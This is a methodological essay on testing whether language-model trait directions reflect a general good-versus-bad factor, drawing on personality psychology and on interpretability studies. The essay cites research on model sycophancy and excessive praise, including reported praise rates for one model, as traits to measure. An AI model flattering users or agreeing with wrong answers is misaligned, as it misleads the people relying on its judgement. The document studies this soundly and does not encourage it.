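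To separate these explanations, researchers asked 619 people to respond to 120 adjectives in 30 sets of four. In the set for achievement-striving, *driven* praises a person who works hard and *workaholic* criticises one, while *easy-going* praises a person who does not strive and *unambitious* criticises one. *Workaholic* and *unambitious* are both critical but describe opposite behaviour, so a factor that reflects evaluation should have both at the negative end, while a factor that reflects adaptive behaviour should not have them at the same end.

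The researchers extracted six factors, which fitted the data well and resembled the Big Five. From the correlations among the six, they then extracted a higher-order factor that looked like the general factor of personality. To find which words made it up, they used the Schmid–Leiman transformation, which converts a hierarchy of factors into direct loadings for each word. If a word loads 0.6 on one of the six factors, and that factor loads 0.5 on the general factor, the word's loading on the general factor is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The part of its loading specific to the lower factor is 0.6 × √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.52.

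The results in *The General Factor of Personality and Evaluation* favoured evaluation over behaviour as the explanation for the general factor. This factor grouped words with similar evaluations but opposite content, such as *unambitious* and *workaholic*, which were both at the negative end. When the researchers isolated it with a more flexible model, the remaining factors grouped words with similar content but different evaluations, such as *driven* and *workaholic*. These factors correlated only weakly with one another, which left little for a general factor of behaviour to explain.

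Evaluation can produce a large factor even when it affects each word less than content does, because all the words share it. Suppose each of 120 words loads 0.4 on evaluation and 0.5 on one of five unrelated kinds of content, with 24 words for each kind. The variance specific to each word is then 0.59. Evaluation has an eigenvalue of 0.59 + 120 × 0.16 = 19.8, or 16 per cent of the total variance, while each kind of content has an eigenvalue of 0.59 + 24 × 0.25 = 6.6, or 5 per cent.

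Leising, Scherbaum and colleagues (2015), in *A model of "substance" and "evaluation" in person judgments*, describe how this happens when people rate people. They treat a rating as

rating = t × T + a × A + error,

where T is what the person is really like, A is how much the rater likes the person, and t and a are weights that depend on the word. *Firm* and *severe* have about the same t and different a. The researchers analysed 189 people's ratings of public figures on 30 adjectives. On a very desirable adjective, raters who liked a figure very much gave scores about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than raters who did not like the figure at all. On a very undesirable one they gave scores about one point lower, and on a neutral one liking made no difference. With the figures' real characteristics held constant, two words that each had an a of 0.30 would correlate 0.24 more strongly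 than their content implied.

The design still applies to trait directions, even though they don't involve such raters, because it only requires that some traits share content but differ in evaluation.

Isolating evaluation can also change which traits group together. Pettersson (2012), in *Evaluation is a Confound in Personality Measurment*, found that once evaluation was isolated, words for positive emotion grouped with words for anger, and factors of personality disorder had undesirable traits at both ends instead of only one. However, isolating evaluation did not strengthen the relation between specific genes and self-reported traits. The genes explained less than 1 per cent of the variance in those traits either way.

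### How selecting clean items favours evaluation

Researchers often trust a factor more when the data have simple structure, meaning that each item loads on one factor and hardly at all on the others. Pettersson and Turkheimer (2010), in *Item selection, evaluation, and simple structure in personality data*, studied the source of this structure. They compared two sets of self-ratings, one on largely unselected trait words and one from a carefully constructed questionnaire, with simulated data that had strong or weak simple structure. The unselected words had little simple structure and the questionnaire had a moderate amount. In both, much of the structure came from a strong dimension of positive versus negative evaluation.

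Selecting items for simple structure, by keeping those with the cleanest loadings, can therefore favour the items that are most plainly good or bad. Selection also hides other possible solutions. Peabody and Goldberg describe how Warren Norman chose 20 of Cattell's 35 scales in 1963 because each belonged clearly to one factor. In later analyses of those 20, the factors could hardly fall anywhere else, because Norman had left out the scales that lay between them.

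In a study of trait directions, sycophancy and blunt honesty are the traits most likely to lie between factors, because sycophancy is undesirable but pleasant in tone, while blunt honesty is desirable but harsh. A researcher who drops traits with weak or mixed loadings would probably remove these first and lose the evidence they provide about what the factor represents.

### Crossing desirability with tone

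The same design works for any two properties that usually go together. For model traits, combining desirability and tone gives four kinds of trait.

| | Sounds harsh | Sounds pleasant |
|---|---|---|
| Undesirable | cruelty, contempt | sycophancy, charming manipulation |
| Desirable | blunt honesty, strictness | kindness, patience |

Suppose a model has two directions at right angles, one for desirability and one for tone, and each trait is a unit vector that loads either +0.5 or −0.5 on each direction. Cruelty loads −0.5 on both, while sycophancy loads −0.5 on desirability and +0.5 on tone. The two squared loadings sum to 0.5, so the other half of each trait's squared length is specific to that trait.

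By comparison, an ordinary list of eight traits might have four like cruelty and four like kindness. Tone matches desirability for every trait, so the two ingredients form a single factor with a squared loading of 0.5. The largest eigenvalue is 0.5 + 8 × 0.5 = 4.5, or 56 per cent of the total of 8. The other seven components account for 6 per cent each.

This 56 per cent doesn't measure how much desirability and tone each contribute. If the traits had a loading of 0.71 on either one and none on the other, the squared loading would still be 0.5 and the component would still account for 56 per cent.

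In the crossed list, desirability and tone have separate components. Each component has an eigenvalue of 0.5 + 8 × 0.25 = 2.5, or 31 per cent of the total variance. Cruelty and sycophancy now have a cosine of zero, because they have the same desirability but opposite tones, while cruelty and kindness have a cosine of −0.5.

Adding only a couple of exceptions partly separates desirability from tone. In a set of eight traits, with three like cruelty, three like kindness, and then sycophancy and blunt honesty, the desirability and tone ratings still correlate at 0.5. The largest component accounts for 44 per cent of the variance and is an equal mixture of the two.

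| Eight traits | Correlation of desirability and tone | Largest component | Next component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone always follows desirability | 1.0 | 56% | 6% |
| Six ordinary traits and two exceptions | 0.5 | 44% | 19% |
| Fully crossed | 0 | 31% | 31% |

Balancing the traits also protects the result from a problem in extraction. The vectors for all eight traits may share a shift away from the same baseline. This shift has the same sign for every trait, whereas desirability and tone are each positive for four traits and negative for four. The shift is therefore a separate component, and centring removes it without affecting desirability or tone.

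The choice of baseline can matter greatly in an unbalanced set. *The Pain Axis* (2026) compares directions for pain with directions for fear and negative emotion in language models. One of its pain directions had a cosine of 0.21 with negative emotion under the study's own extraction method and 0.14 when all directions used a shared set of control texts. The cosine rose to 0.77 when all directions used a common neutral baseline and the researchers removed noise with the same neutral texts. Depending on which figure they saw, a reader could conclude that pain is nearly separate from negative emotion in general or mostly the same thing.

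### Why equal components need ratings

The two components of the crossed list are the same size, so any rotation of them is equally good. The table shows the eight traits' loadings on two of the possible pairs of axes.

| Traits | Desirability and tone as axes | Axes turned by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Cruelty, contempt | −0.56, −0.56 | −0.79, 0 |
| Sycophancy, charming manipulation | −0.56, 0.56 | 0, 0.79 |
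| Blunt honesty, strictness | 0.56, −0.56 | 0, −0.79 |
| Kindness, patience | 0.56, 0.56 | 0.79, 0 |

In the right-hand column, one axis runs from cruelty and contempt to kindness and patience. A researcher could easily call it good versus bad, even though sycophancy and charming manipulation load zero on it. The other axis runs from blunt honesty to sycophancy and might be named "smoothness". Varimax would produce these axes because every loading on them is either high or zero, so rotating to simple structure gives the wrong answer here.

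Independent ratings of desirability and tone determine where the axes belong. One method is to multiply each trait direction by the trait's desirability rating and add up the results, then do the same with the tone ratings. In the crossed list, the two sums are at right angles, and each has a cosine of 0.89 with the ingredient it estimates. If desirability has a larger effect than tone, the components no longer explain equal shares of the variance. With loadings of 0.6 on desirability and 0.4 on tone, they explain 42 and 22 per cent of it, and the analysis recovers the two axes without the ratings, though the ratings are still needed to name them.

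However, eight directions in a space of thousands of dimensions can be combined to fit almost any ratings. A sum weighted by desirability would put the eight traits in roughly the right order even if the model had no direction for desirability. The estimate is useful only if it also correctly orders traits that were not used to compute it, such as generosity, spite, flirtatious lying and stern loyalty.

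The ratings can bring the problem back, because people who dislike cruelty may rate a cruel answer as harsh even when its wording is mild. Averaging more raters will not remove a bias that they share. *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?* (Leising, Borgstede and colleagues, 2025) argues that when people judge other people, an average over many judges can be highly reliable even though much of that reliability comes from shared attitudes. One group should therefore rate desirability and another should rate tone, and the tone raters should see only the responses, without the trait names.

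An automatic measure of tone avoids human raters but can have the same bias. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) uses a measure that compares how likely a text is after phrases such as "My friend said" with how likely it is after phrases such as "The enemy said". The warm speakers are a friend, lover, mentor and idol, and the cold ones are a stranger, enemy, examiner and dictator. People expect enemies and dictators to behave badly, whereas an examiner is only distant. A cruel remark could therefore score as cold partly because of what it proposes. Formal text also scores low, even if it doesn't sound harsh.

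### The disputed tone of sycophancy

Sycophancy is the most familiar example of an undesirable trait with a pleasant tone, but sycophantic responses can also sound neutral. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement, and showed that each can be steered without disrupting the others. A model can agree that a wrong answer is right in one flat sentence. If the extraction prompts produce mostly this kind of agreement, sycophancy belongs near the middle of the tone scale.

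Even praise may be less effusive than expected. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) reports that when models praise excessively, they mostly overrate what the user wrote or concluded, for example by calling an answer strong and nuanced, and seldom flatter the user's character or effort. The researchers suggest that this may make such praise harder to detect with generic measures of sentiment. Excessive praise also varies by subject, appearing in 41.9 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses about moral reasoning but only 0.3 per cent of those about chemistry. A study should therefore extract praise and agreement as separate traits, use questions that give the model something to praise, and classify each trait by its rated tone.

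The contrast can also change what a sycophancy direction contains. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) uses personas such as a flatterer and a people-pleaser for sycophancy, and a critic, a contrarian and a blunt advisor for its absence. Subtracting the blunt advisor from the flatterer gives a difference in tone as well as honesty. If the flatterer loads −0.5 on desirability and +0.5 on tone, and the blunt advisor has the opposite loadings, the result is −1 on desirability and +1 on tone. An honest, tactful advisor would be a better contrast for isolating desirability, because the two tones would cancel. To isolate tone, one could compare the flatterer with an equally dishonest but rude persona.

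### Desirable harsh traits that models soften

Chat models learn to be polite, so blunt honesty and strictness may be hard to extract. A model told to be blunt may still open with praise and hedge its criticism. If the softened responses sound neutral instead of harsh, the correlation between desirability and tone in the eight-trait list rises from 0 to 0.30, even though the list still looks balanced from the trait names.

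A filter on the judge's scores can remove such traits. Lu and colleagues kept a trait only if enough of its prompt pairs changed the judge's score by at least 50 points out of 100. If blunt honesty and strictness failed a similar test, desirability and tone would have a correlation of 0.5 across the other six traits, and the largest component would account for 42 per cent instead of 31. Undesirable traits can drop out too. In *PERSONA*, *self-interested* was hard to activate even with strong steering. A study should therefore count lost traits in all four groups.

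A separate score for harshness would reveal the softening. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) includes a suitable rubric for a "sharply critical" style. Mild criticism that the model hedges or buries in praise scores low, and the language should be firm but not abusive. The judge must ignore factual correctness, which keeps harshness separate from honesty. Researchers could use a rubric like this to select blunt responses and a second judge to check that the criticism is accurate.

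Prompts for these traits need to exclude contempt explicitly. An instruction to be harsh could produce insults, which would also bring blunt honesty closer to cruelty in desirability. The instruction "Point out every serious error plainly, because the author wants to fix them" combines bluntness with a good purpose.

### Pairs that differ in extremity

Unfavourable words often describe a greater degree of a behaviour than favourable ones do. "Workaholic" usually implies more drive than "driven", and "severe" implies more strictness than "firm". An apparent evaluative factor could therefore be a factor of excess, with moderate traits at one end and extreme ones at the other.

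Word pairs that balance the content can still differ in extremity. Suppose *firm* stands for 1 unit of strictness and *severe* for 1.5, while *lenient* stands for −1 and *lax* for −1.5. Subtracting *firm* from *severe* leaves 0.5 units of strictness plus the difference in evaluation, and subtracting *lenient* from *lax* leaves −0.5 units plus the difference in evaluation. Averaging the two results cancels the strictness but not the extremity, because each unfavourable word is half a unit further from the middle than its favourable partner. If a model has a direction for extreme behaviour, the average will include it. The same concern applies to the negative end of Pettersson and colleagues' general factor, where *unambitious* and *workaholic* are both extremes.

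The two-by-two list can also become unbalanced if some traits are more extreme than others. In Leising and colleagues' model, words vary in evaluative weight, and the eight traits probably do too. Suppose people rate cruelty and contempt at −3, sycophancy and charming manipulation at −1.5, blunt honesty and strictness at +1, and kindness and patience at +3. Even if the four harsh traits are equally harsh and the four pleasant ones equally pleasant, desirability and tone correlate at 0.38. Replacing cruelty and contempt with milder faults such as grumpiness and impatience would bring the correlation closer to zero.

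The list also needs extreme desirable traits, such as heroic generosity, and mild undesirable ones, such as slight carelessness, so that researchers can separate extremity from undesirability. Raters can score how extreme the responses are, and the researchers can add this score to the regression along with desirability and tone. Eight traits are too few for three predictors, so separating all three requires several traits for each combination of desirability, tone and extremity. Using four traits for each of the eight combinations would require 32 traits.

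## Checking whether the factor survives a different set of traits

Even a well-balanced list is only one of many that researchers could have drawn from the same pool, and another list might have produced a different first component. In his lecture, Revelle quotes J. P. Guilford, a major contributor to factor analysis, who wrote in 1975 that a theorist needs to find the same factors again with different samples of tests as well as different people. Most of this checking takes little computation for trait directions, because once researchers have extracted them, they can recompute the components from any subset of traits without generating more responses.

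### Drawing balanced subsets

The first step is to repeatedly split the traits at random into two halves with the same mix of desirability. Suppose a study has 90 trait directions, of which 30 are undesirable, 30 neutral and 30 desirable. The researchers randomly place 15 of each kind in one half and the other 15 in the second. They do this 1,000 times, and for each half they record the first component, its share of the variance, and the correlation between its loadings and the desirability ratings.

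Without the balancing, the number of faults in each half would vary by chance, and the size of the component would vary with it. If the study also crosses desirability with tone, the draw should preserve that balance too.

Comparing two halves of the trait list that share no traits is a stricter test than comparing overlapping subsets, because two lists that share most of their traits will give similar components whatever the traits are. Researchers can also deliberately vary the balance, using subsets in which 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the traits are undesirable. If the direction of the first component changes as that percentage rises, the original result depended on the mix of traits.

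### Comparing the components by cosine

The second step is to take the cosine between the first components of the two halves. The halves have no traits in common, but their components can be compared because all trait directions from one model and layer lie in the same activation space. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so each one should first be pointed towards its desirable end.

How high the cosine should be depends on the number of traits. In the shared-direction model, where each trait has a loading of a (or −a) on a common direction g, two halves with n such traits each have first components with an expected cosine of

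na² / (na² + 1 − a²).

With a = 0.6, the cosine is 0.74 for five traits per half, 0.85 for ten and 0.96 for forty. With a = 0.3, it is 0.50 for ten traits per half and 0.80 for forty. A low cosine can therefore mean that there is no common factor or that the halves are too small to locate a weak one. Repeating the splits with increasingly large halves helps to distinguish these cases, because the cosine should rise if there is a common factor.

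The cosine also needs a baseline, and the chance level for random directions, about 0.017, is too low because trait directions occupy only a small part of the space. Geng and colleagues report a participation ratio of 5.16 for their 385 traits. This is the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, so the variance is about as concentrated as if it were split equally among five components. Two sums of those 385 directions with independent random weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.44 (1/√5.16), positive or negative, so a cosine of 0.4 between two halves would be unremarkable.

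Sometimes the first component changes because two components have swapped places. If warmth and competence are about equally large, warmth may come first in one half of the traits and competence in the other, and the cosine between the two first components will be near zero. Researchers can check for this by measuring how much of one half's first component lies in the plane of the other half's first two components. If its cosines with those two are 0.1 and 0.9, its cosine with the plane is √(0.01 + 0.81), or 0.91, so it still lies mostly in that plane and the change is mainly in the order of the components.

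### When only the loadings are available

Cosines between components are not available when a paper publishes only its loadings, or when the components come from different models, which have different activation spaces. The usual substitute is Tucker's congruence coefficient. If ℓᵢ and mᵢ are the loadings of trait i in the two analyses,

φ = Σℓᵢmᵢ / √(Σℓᵢ² Σmᵢ²).

This is the cosine between the two lists of loadings, so both analyses must include the same traits. It cannot compare two halves with no traits in common.

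By convention, a coefficient of at least 0.85 indicates the same factor, though under a stricter reading 0.85 to 0.94 indicates fair similarity and only 0.95 or above indicates the same factor. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* describes such cut-offs as mostly rules of thumb. Significance tests are of limited help because coefficients below 0.80 are often significant, even when the factors are known to differ.

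Unrelated factors can agree surprisingly well by chance. Korth and Tucker studied this in *The Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data* (1975) by matching factors that resembled one another only by luck. When Hunter and colleagues shuffled their data, the 95th percentile of the congruence coefficient was 0.58, compared with at least 0.92 for their three factors in the real data. Chance coefficients are high partly because an analyst pairs each factor with its best match and ignores the sign.

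One-sided lists cause a worse problem. Suppose every trait is a fault and all the loadings lie between 0.4 and 0.9 in both analyses, but the traits that load highly in one don't tend to load highly in the other. The congruence coefficient will still be about 0.95, because it does not subtract the average loading. The ordinary correlation does subtract it, and would be about zero. For one-ended traits, a study should report both figures. For two-ended traits, the congruence coefficient is safer, because reversing a scale in both analyses leaves it unchanged but can change the correlation.

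Lu and colleagues put text written by the chat version of Gemma 2 27B through the base version, which has had no training as an assistant, and the components for character roles were nearly identical in the two models. This suggests that the components existed before the assistant training. But both analyses used the same roles and text, so the agreement between the two models cannot show whether different roles would have given different components.

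### Dropping one cluster of near-synonyms at a time

Random splits rarely remove a whole group of near-synonyms. If a list has eight words for cruelty, nearly every half will contain several of them, and they may shift every first component in the same direction. The third step is therefore to group the traits by meaning, delete one group at a time and recompute the first component.

The earlier example of ten faults, four of which were words for cruelty, shows why the check should compare the first components' directions as well as their shares of the variance. The first component accounts for 48 per cent of the variance with all ten traits, and 47 per cent of what is left without the cruelty words. Although these shares are almost the same, the two components have a cosine of only 0.87. If the ten faults had all been equally distinct, with pairwise cosines of 0.36, deleting any four would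 have left a cosine of 0.95 between the two components.

Researchers should compare each deletion with the deletion of the same number of randomly chosen traits. If deleting one family of traits moves the component much further than the random deletion does, the component partly reflected what that family has in common, such as cruelty. The researchers can then replace the family with its average direction and check whether the component returns to its original direction.

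### Predicting the loadings of new traits

The checks so far test whether the component is stable. The fourth step examines what it represents by using desirability ratings to predict the loadings of traits that weren't used to compute the component.

Researchers can divide the traits into five groups, keeping near-synonyms together so that *cruel* does not help predict *vicious*. They compute the component from four groups and fit a line that predicts loadings from desirability. They then compare the cosine between each trait in the fifth group and the component with the line's prediction. They do this five times, leaving out a different group each time.

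Holding traits out matters because using a trait to calculate a component raises the trait's loading on it. In the shared-direction model with ten faults and a = 0.6, each of the ten has a loading of 0.65 on the first component, while an eleventh fault, left out of the calculation, would have a loading of 0.55.

The prediction has to beat one that ignores desirability. If the traits are all faults, the held-out loadings will be similar, so guessing the average will work well and desirability will add little. Such a baseline can be strong, as in Hunter and colleagues' forecasts of the side effects of fine-tuning. Forecasts based on the correlations between human traits had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the results, while assuming that each run would resemble the average of the others gave 0.58.

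The regression then includes tone and extremity alongside desirability, as alternative explanations for the loadings. Suppose a component actually follows tone, with a correlation of 0.8, and tone and desirability also correlate at 0.8 across the traits. Desirability will correlate with the loadings at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 through tone alone, which could be mistaken for good evidence of a moral axis. Adding tone to the regression reduces the coefficient for desirability to zero.

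That only works if the ratings of tone are accurate. If their reliability is 0.7 and the desirability ratings are perfect, desirability keeps a coefficient of 0.35 even though it has no effect of its own, because it stands in for the part of tone that the raters missed. Collecting 200 ratings of desirability and only three of tone therefore biases the comparison toward desirability. The overlap between the predictors also reduces precision. At a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of each coefficient is 1.67 times what it would be if the predictors were unrelated, and making up for that takes nearly three times as many traits. It is easier to cross desirability with tone when choosing the list.

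### Extracting more factors and rotating them

The fifth step is to extract two, three and more factors and check whether the evaluative factor stays whole, since a one-factor solution always contains a factor. If it splits, perhaps into warmth and competence, each part needs its own comparison with the desirability ratings. Geng and colleagues' model has plenty of structure beyond the largest component. After they removed that component from every direction, the correlation between the model's table of trait similarities and the human one was still 0.61, down from 0.765.

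Parallel analysis, one guide to the number of factors, keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the eigenvalues from random data of the same shape. The number it supports depends on how much data there is. In Hunter and colleagues' study, it supported three factors in two models and four in another, but only one or two when the data were limited to the 14 to 18 versions of each model that they had fine-tuned to raise a trait.

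Rotation can then hide a general factor, as in the early example of cruelty, sycophancy and hallucination. Suppose there are twelve faults in three groups of four, such as malice, dishonesty and recklessness. Each fault loads 0.7 on its group's factor, and the three factors correlate at 0.5. An oblique rotation recovers both the loadings and the correlations. An orthogonal rotation gives each fault a loading of 0.66 on its group's factor and 0.16 on each of the other two. Many published tables omit loadings below 0.3 or 0.4 for readability, which would remove the 0.16 loadings and make the three groups look unrelated.

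Yet the general factor in this example is large. Revelle gives the standard measure of its size,

ω = (Σcᵢ)² / V,

where cᵢ is the loading of trait i on the general factor and V is the variance of the total score. Each fault has a general loading of 0.7 × √0.5, or 0.49, and the general factor accounts for 66 per cent of the variance in the total.

*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) has a real table of this kind, for features of how AI agents carry out tasks. After parallel analysis and a varimax rotation, the proportion of planning has loadings of 0.78 and 0.53 on the two factors, and late-stage reasoning has loadings of 0.16 and 0.94. A reader who looks for the highest number in each row will assign planning to the first factor and late-stage reasoning to the second. On an axis halfway between the factors, however, their loadings are 0.93 and 0.78.

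A study should therefore not publish only the table from an orthogonal rotation. Oblique methods also have a weakness, because the analyst can usually set how strongly the factors may correlate. A correlation of 0.5 between factors is more convincing if it persists when that setting changes.

### How much a given number of traits allows

When a study correlates loadings with desirability, its sample size is the number of traits, so generating more responses per trait does not increase it. On the Fisher scale, which replaces r with ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), the standard error of a correlation is 1/√(n − 3) for n independent traits. The table gives this standard error for the numbers of traits in the studies by Nghiem and colleagues, Hunter and colleagues, and Geng and colleagues.

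| Traits | Standard error (Fisher scale) | 95% interval if the observed correlation is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.50 | −0.28 to 0.93 |
| 24 | 0.22 | 0.26 to 0.81 |
| 385 | 0.05 | 0.53 to 0.66 |

With seven traits, an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a wide range of true correlations, including zero. With twenty-four traits, it is enough to show that some relation exists, but rarely enough to show whether desirability or tone predicts the loadings better.

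Traits are not independent, so the real errors are larger than these, and may be much larger for a big trait set. The first component accounts for 37 per cent of the variance in Geng and colleagues' directions, so traits' scores on almost any direction will partly reflect it. Given how the rest of the variance is spread, the scores of the 385 traits on a randomly chosen direction would typically have a correlation of about 0.5, positive or negative, with their loadings on the first component. The formula would put that correlation more than ten standard errors from zero, even though the direction was chosen at random.

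Shuffling the desirability ratings among individual traits does not solve this, because it separates near-synonyms that would normally have similar ratings, which makes the shuffled correlations too small. Researchers can instead shuffle the ratings between whole clusters of similar traits, or compare the correlation for desirability with those for a thousand random directions. Geng and colleagues had a related problem when comparing two tables of 73,920 pairs. The pairs come from only 385 traits, so the team shuffled the traits and rearranged the pairs to match.

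### The dark factor of personality

Psychologists have run these checks unusually thoroughly on a factor drawn only from undesirable traits. In 2018, Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed the dark factor of personality, or D, as the common core of all "aversive" traits, such as egoism, sadism and spitefulness. They define D as a tendency to pursue one's own advantage at other people's expense, together with beliefs that justify doing so, and compare it to the general factor of intelligence.

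*Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality and low Honesty-Humility* (Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the original studies, from 2014, in which 1,261 members of a German survey panel filled in nine questionnaires on aversive traits and one on general personality. The researchers estimated D with a bifactor model, in which every questionnaire item loads on the general factor and on a narrower one, and all the factors are uncorrelated. *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig, 2019) later made D easier to measure by using seven samples, with more than 165,000 people in total, to select sets of 70, 35 and 16 items.

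*On the (number of) aversive traits it takes to approximate the common core* (Horsten, Moshagen and Hilbig, 2023) is the most direct test of whether D depends on the choice of traits. The researchers used data from 1,676 people who had answered questionnaires on 16 aversive traits. They estimated D from all 16 traits, then from each of the 63,002 possible combinations of two to eleven traits, and correlated people's scores on each reduced factor with their scores on the full one.

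The median correlation was 0.96. With four traits the median was 0.90, and with six or more, 99 per cent of the combinations had correlations above 0.93. Small sets were less dependable, and the lowest 1 per cent of trait pairs had correlations of 0.52 or below. The Dark Triad (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy), the set psychologists usually study, had a correlation of only 0.85, slightly below the median for three traits. Horsten and colleagues attribute this to a narcissism questionnaire that mostly measures self-admiration.

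Sets that included sadism also did poorly, probably because almost everyone rejected its extreme items. The average answer to these items was 1.44 on a scale from 1 to 5, which leaves little variation to analyse.

These correlations are less impressive than they look because the reduced and full factors share traits. If the factors were simple sums of trait scores, the sum of six traits would correlate at 0.61 with the sum of all 16 even if the traits were uncorrelated. If every pair of traits correlated at 0.4, the figure would be 0.94 for six traits and 0.89 for four, close to what the researchers found. Under the same assumption, two sets of six with no trait in common would correlate at only 0.80. The high correlations therefore follow largely from the overlap and from moderate correlations between the traits. They don't require a single common cause, because correlations of 0.4 can also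 arise from many separate influences, each shared by several traits but none by all of them.

Still, we can fairly conclude that D is stable across sets of aversive traits, though psychologists have argued for years about what it represents. The main rival is low honesty-humility, one of six dimensions in the HEXACO model, which came out of studies of trait words. People low in honesty-humility flatter others to get favours, are willing to cheat and feel entitled to privileges. Hodson and colleagues argued in 2018 that the common core of the Dark Triad traits is almost entirely low honesty-humility, with up to 90 per cent of the variance shared. *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality in the workplace* (2026) lists low agreeableness, from the Big Five, as another candidate.

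Horsten and colleagues (2021) defend D as a construct separate from low honesty-humility. Across four studies with more than 2,500 people, the two correlated at 0.81, sharing about 66 per cent of their variance. They point out that foot length and body weight, which are obviously different things, correlate at 0.82 in men. Low honesty-humility predicted pretentiousness better than D alone could, while D added to the prediction of distrustful beliefs and lack of empathy. D also correlates at −0.45 with agreeableness and −0.32 with conscientiousness, so it extends beyond a single HEXACO dimension.

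D predicted aversive traits four years later better than low honesty-humility did. However, the researchers had estimated D from the same nine questionnaires they were trying to predict, which gave it an advantage. The results on pretentiousness and empathy are better evidence because they come from testing predictions about how the two constructs should differ. They also fit the definitions, since disregard for others is part of D, whereas the HEXACO model places empathy under emotionality, a separate dimension from honesty-humility.

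The choice of traits may also explain part of the gap between 90 and 66 per cent. Hodson and colleagues' figure is for the core of the Dark Triad, which correlates at only 0.85 with the core of all 16 traits. Honesty-humility could therefore account for nearly all of the Dark Triad's core and still miss part of the core of the larger set.

All the evidence that bears on this dispute comes from outside the aversive traits, from measures of honesty, agreeableness, empathy and distrust. The 63,002 combinations could not have settled it, because they consisted only of aversive traits. A core of selfishness, low honesty-humility or plain undesirability would have been present in every combination and would have been equally stable. Moshagen and his colleagues can accept this, because they set out to find what aversive traits have in common and did not need the factor to order all traits from good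 to bad.

If a study of trait directions needs to check whether its factor survives a different set of traits, resampling a list of faults is not enough. Drawing a thousand sets of faults would measure their shared direction more precisely, but it would not show whether that direction represents badness, harsh wording or departure from the model's default behavior.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
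| The first component changes from one balanced half to another, however large the halves | No stable factor |
| The first component changes, but the plane of the first two does not | Two stable dimensions of similar size, neither of them dominant |
| The component is stable until one family of near-synonyms is removed | A factor specific to that family, such as cruelty |
| The component is stable across many sets of faults, with no other traits tested | Faults have something in common, which could be badness, tone or distance from the default |
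| Desirability predicts held-out loadings, but not once tone or extremity is in the regression | A factor of tone or extremity |
| Desirability predicts held-out loadings in a balanced pool, even with equally reliable ratings of tone and extremity in the regression | A good-versus-bad factor |
| An orthogonal table shows separate factors, but the oblique factors correlate | A general factor that the rotation has hidden, whose meaning still needs testing |
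| The oblique factors are close to uncorrelated | Several separate factors and no general one |

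## Reading the trait lists of published language-model studies

In the main language-model studies, researchers chose traits to catch faults, cover the Big Five or map the characters a model can play, and none chose them to test for a good-versus-bad factor. The balance of good and bad traits in each set, shown in the table, limits what its results can show about such a factor. Only Zeng and colleagues collected desirability ratings, for 17 traits of a clinician, so the other counts are based on the ordinary meaning of the trait names.

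| Study | Source of the traits | Undesirable | Desirable | Neutral or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 7 traits | Researchers' choice | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| *PERSONA*, 10 traits | Both ends of the Big Five | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Hunter and colleagues, 19 traits | Psychology and AI safety | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Zeng and colleagues, 19 general traits | Earlier literature | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Zeng and colleagues, 17 clinician traits | Clinical literature | 10 | 7 | 0 |
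| Lu and colleagues, 240 traits | Drawn up with Claude Sonnet 4 | Unrated | Unrated | Unrated |

### Lists made up mostly of faults

Chen and colleagues concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination, but according to Anthropic's summary, they also ran experiments with politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Zeng and colleagues reuse all seven traits but list politeness as *impolite*, so five of the seven are faults. People usually like the other two, humour and optimism, and none of the seven is plainly neutral.

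A list of faults makes sense for monitoring a model, which was one of the main aims, but the results can easily look like evidence of a shared "bad" factor. When Chen and colleagues trained models on maths problems with wrong answers, the models showed evil and sycophancy as well as hallucination. A general move towards "bad" would explain this, but so would any change that made the model less like its usual self, because an ordinary assistant rarely shows any of the three. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would have had to check whether the flawed maths also brought out a rare but harmless trait, such as whimsy.

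The directions also activate on things their names don't describe. Anthropic reports that requests for romantic or sexual role-play activated the sycophancy vector, although playing a part is not the same as insincere flattery.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) suggests a more specific component that faults might share. A crosscoder breaks the activations of two models into thousands of simpler features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. The researchers looked for the features closest to each persona vector. As expected, features for violence and manipulation were close to the evil vector, but a feature for "elaborate philosophical/dramatic prose" was among the ten closest to both the evil and hallucination vectors. The researchers suggest that it may be a general role-playing feature. It can only be a small part of the two vectors, since no feature had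 a cosine above 0.38 with any persona vector, which corresponds to 14 per cent of the vector's squared length.

Extraction prompts may add theatricality to the trait vectors. The four main traits in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* are evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous, so three of the four are faults. One of the prompts for sycophancy describes a man whose need to please is almost pathological and whose words are an empty echo of other people's thoughts. The contrasting prompt describes him in plain terms as someone who values honesty and gives careful feedback. A model will probably continue the first prompt more theatrically than the second, and the difference in activations would then include theatricality.

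Zeng and colleagues' list of 19 general traits includes the seven traits but is more balanced. The researchers steered Qwen3-8B with every possible pair of the 19 and grouped the 171 pairs by whether both traits were still expressed. The average cosines they report for each group imply a mean of about 0.10 over all 171 pairs.

That mean is informative because the list has nearly as many desirable traits as undesirable ones. A good-versus-bad axis adds a positive amount to the cosine of two traits on the same side and a negative amount to the cosine of two traits on opposite sides, and in this list these contributions almost cancel. If every desirable or undesirable trait had a loading of ±0.6 on the axis, the axis would contribute about −0.01 to the mean. The directions must therefore have something else in common. All 19 could share a component, such as the contrast with the same sort of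 baseline, or the directions for undesirable traits could resemble one another without the desirable ones being their opposites. A good-versus-bad axis could exist as well, but it can't be detected from the mean cosine.

### Two versions of the Big Five

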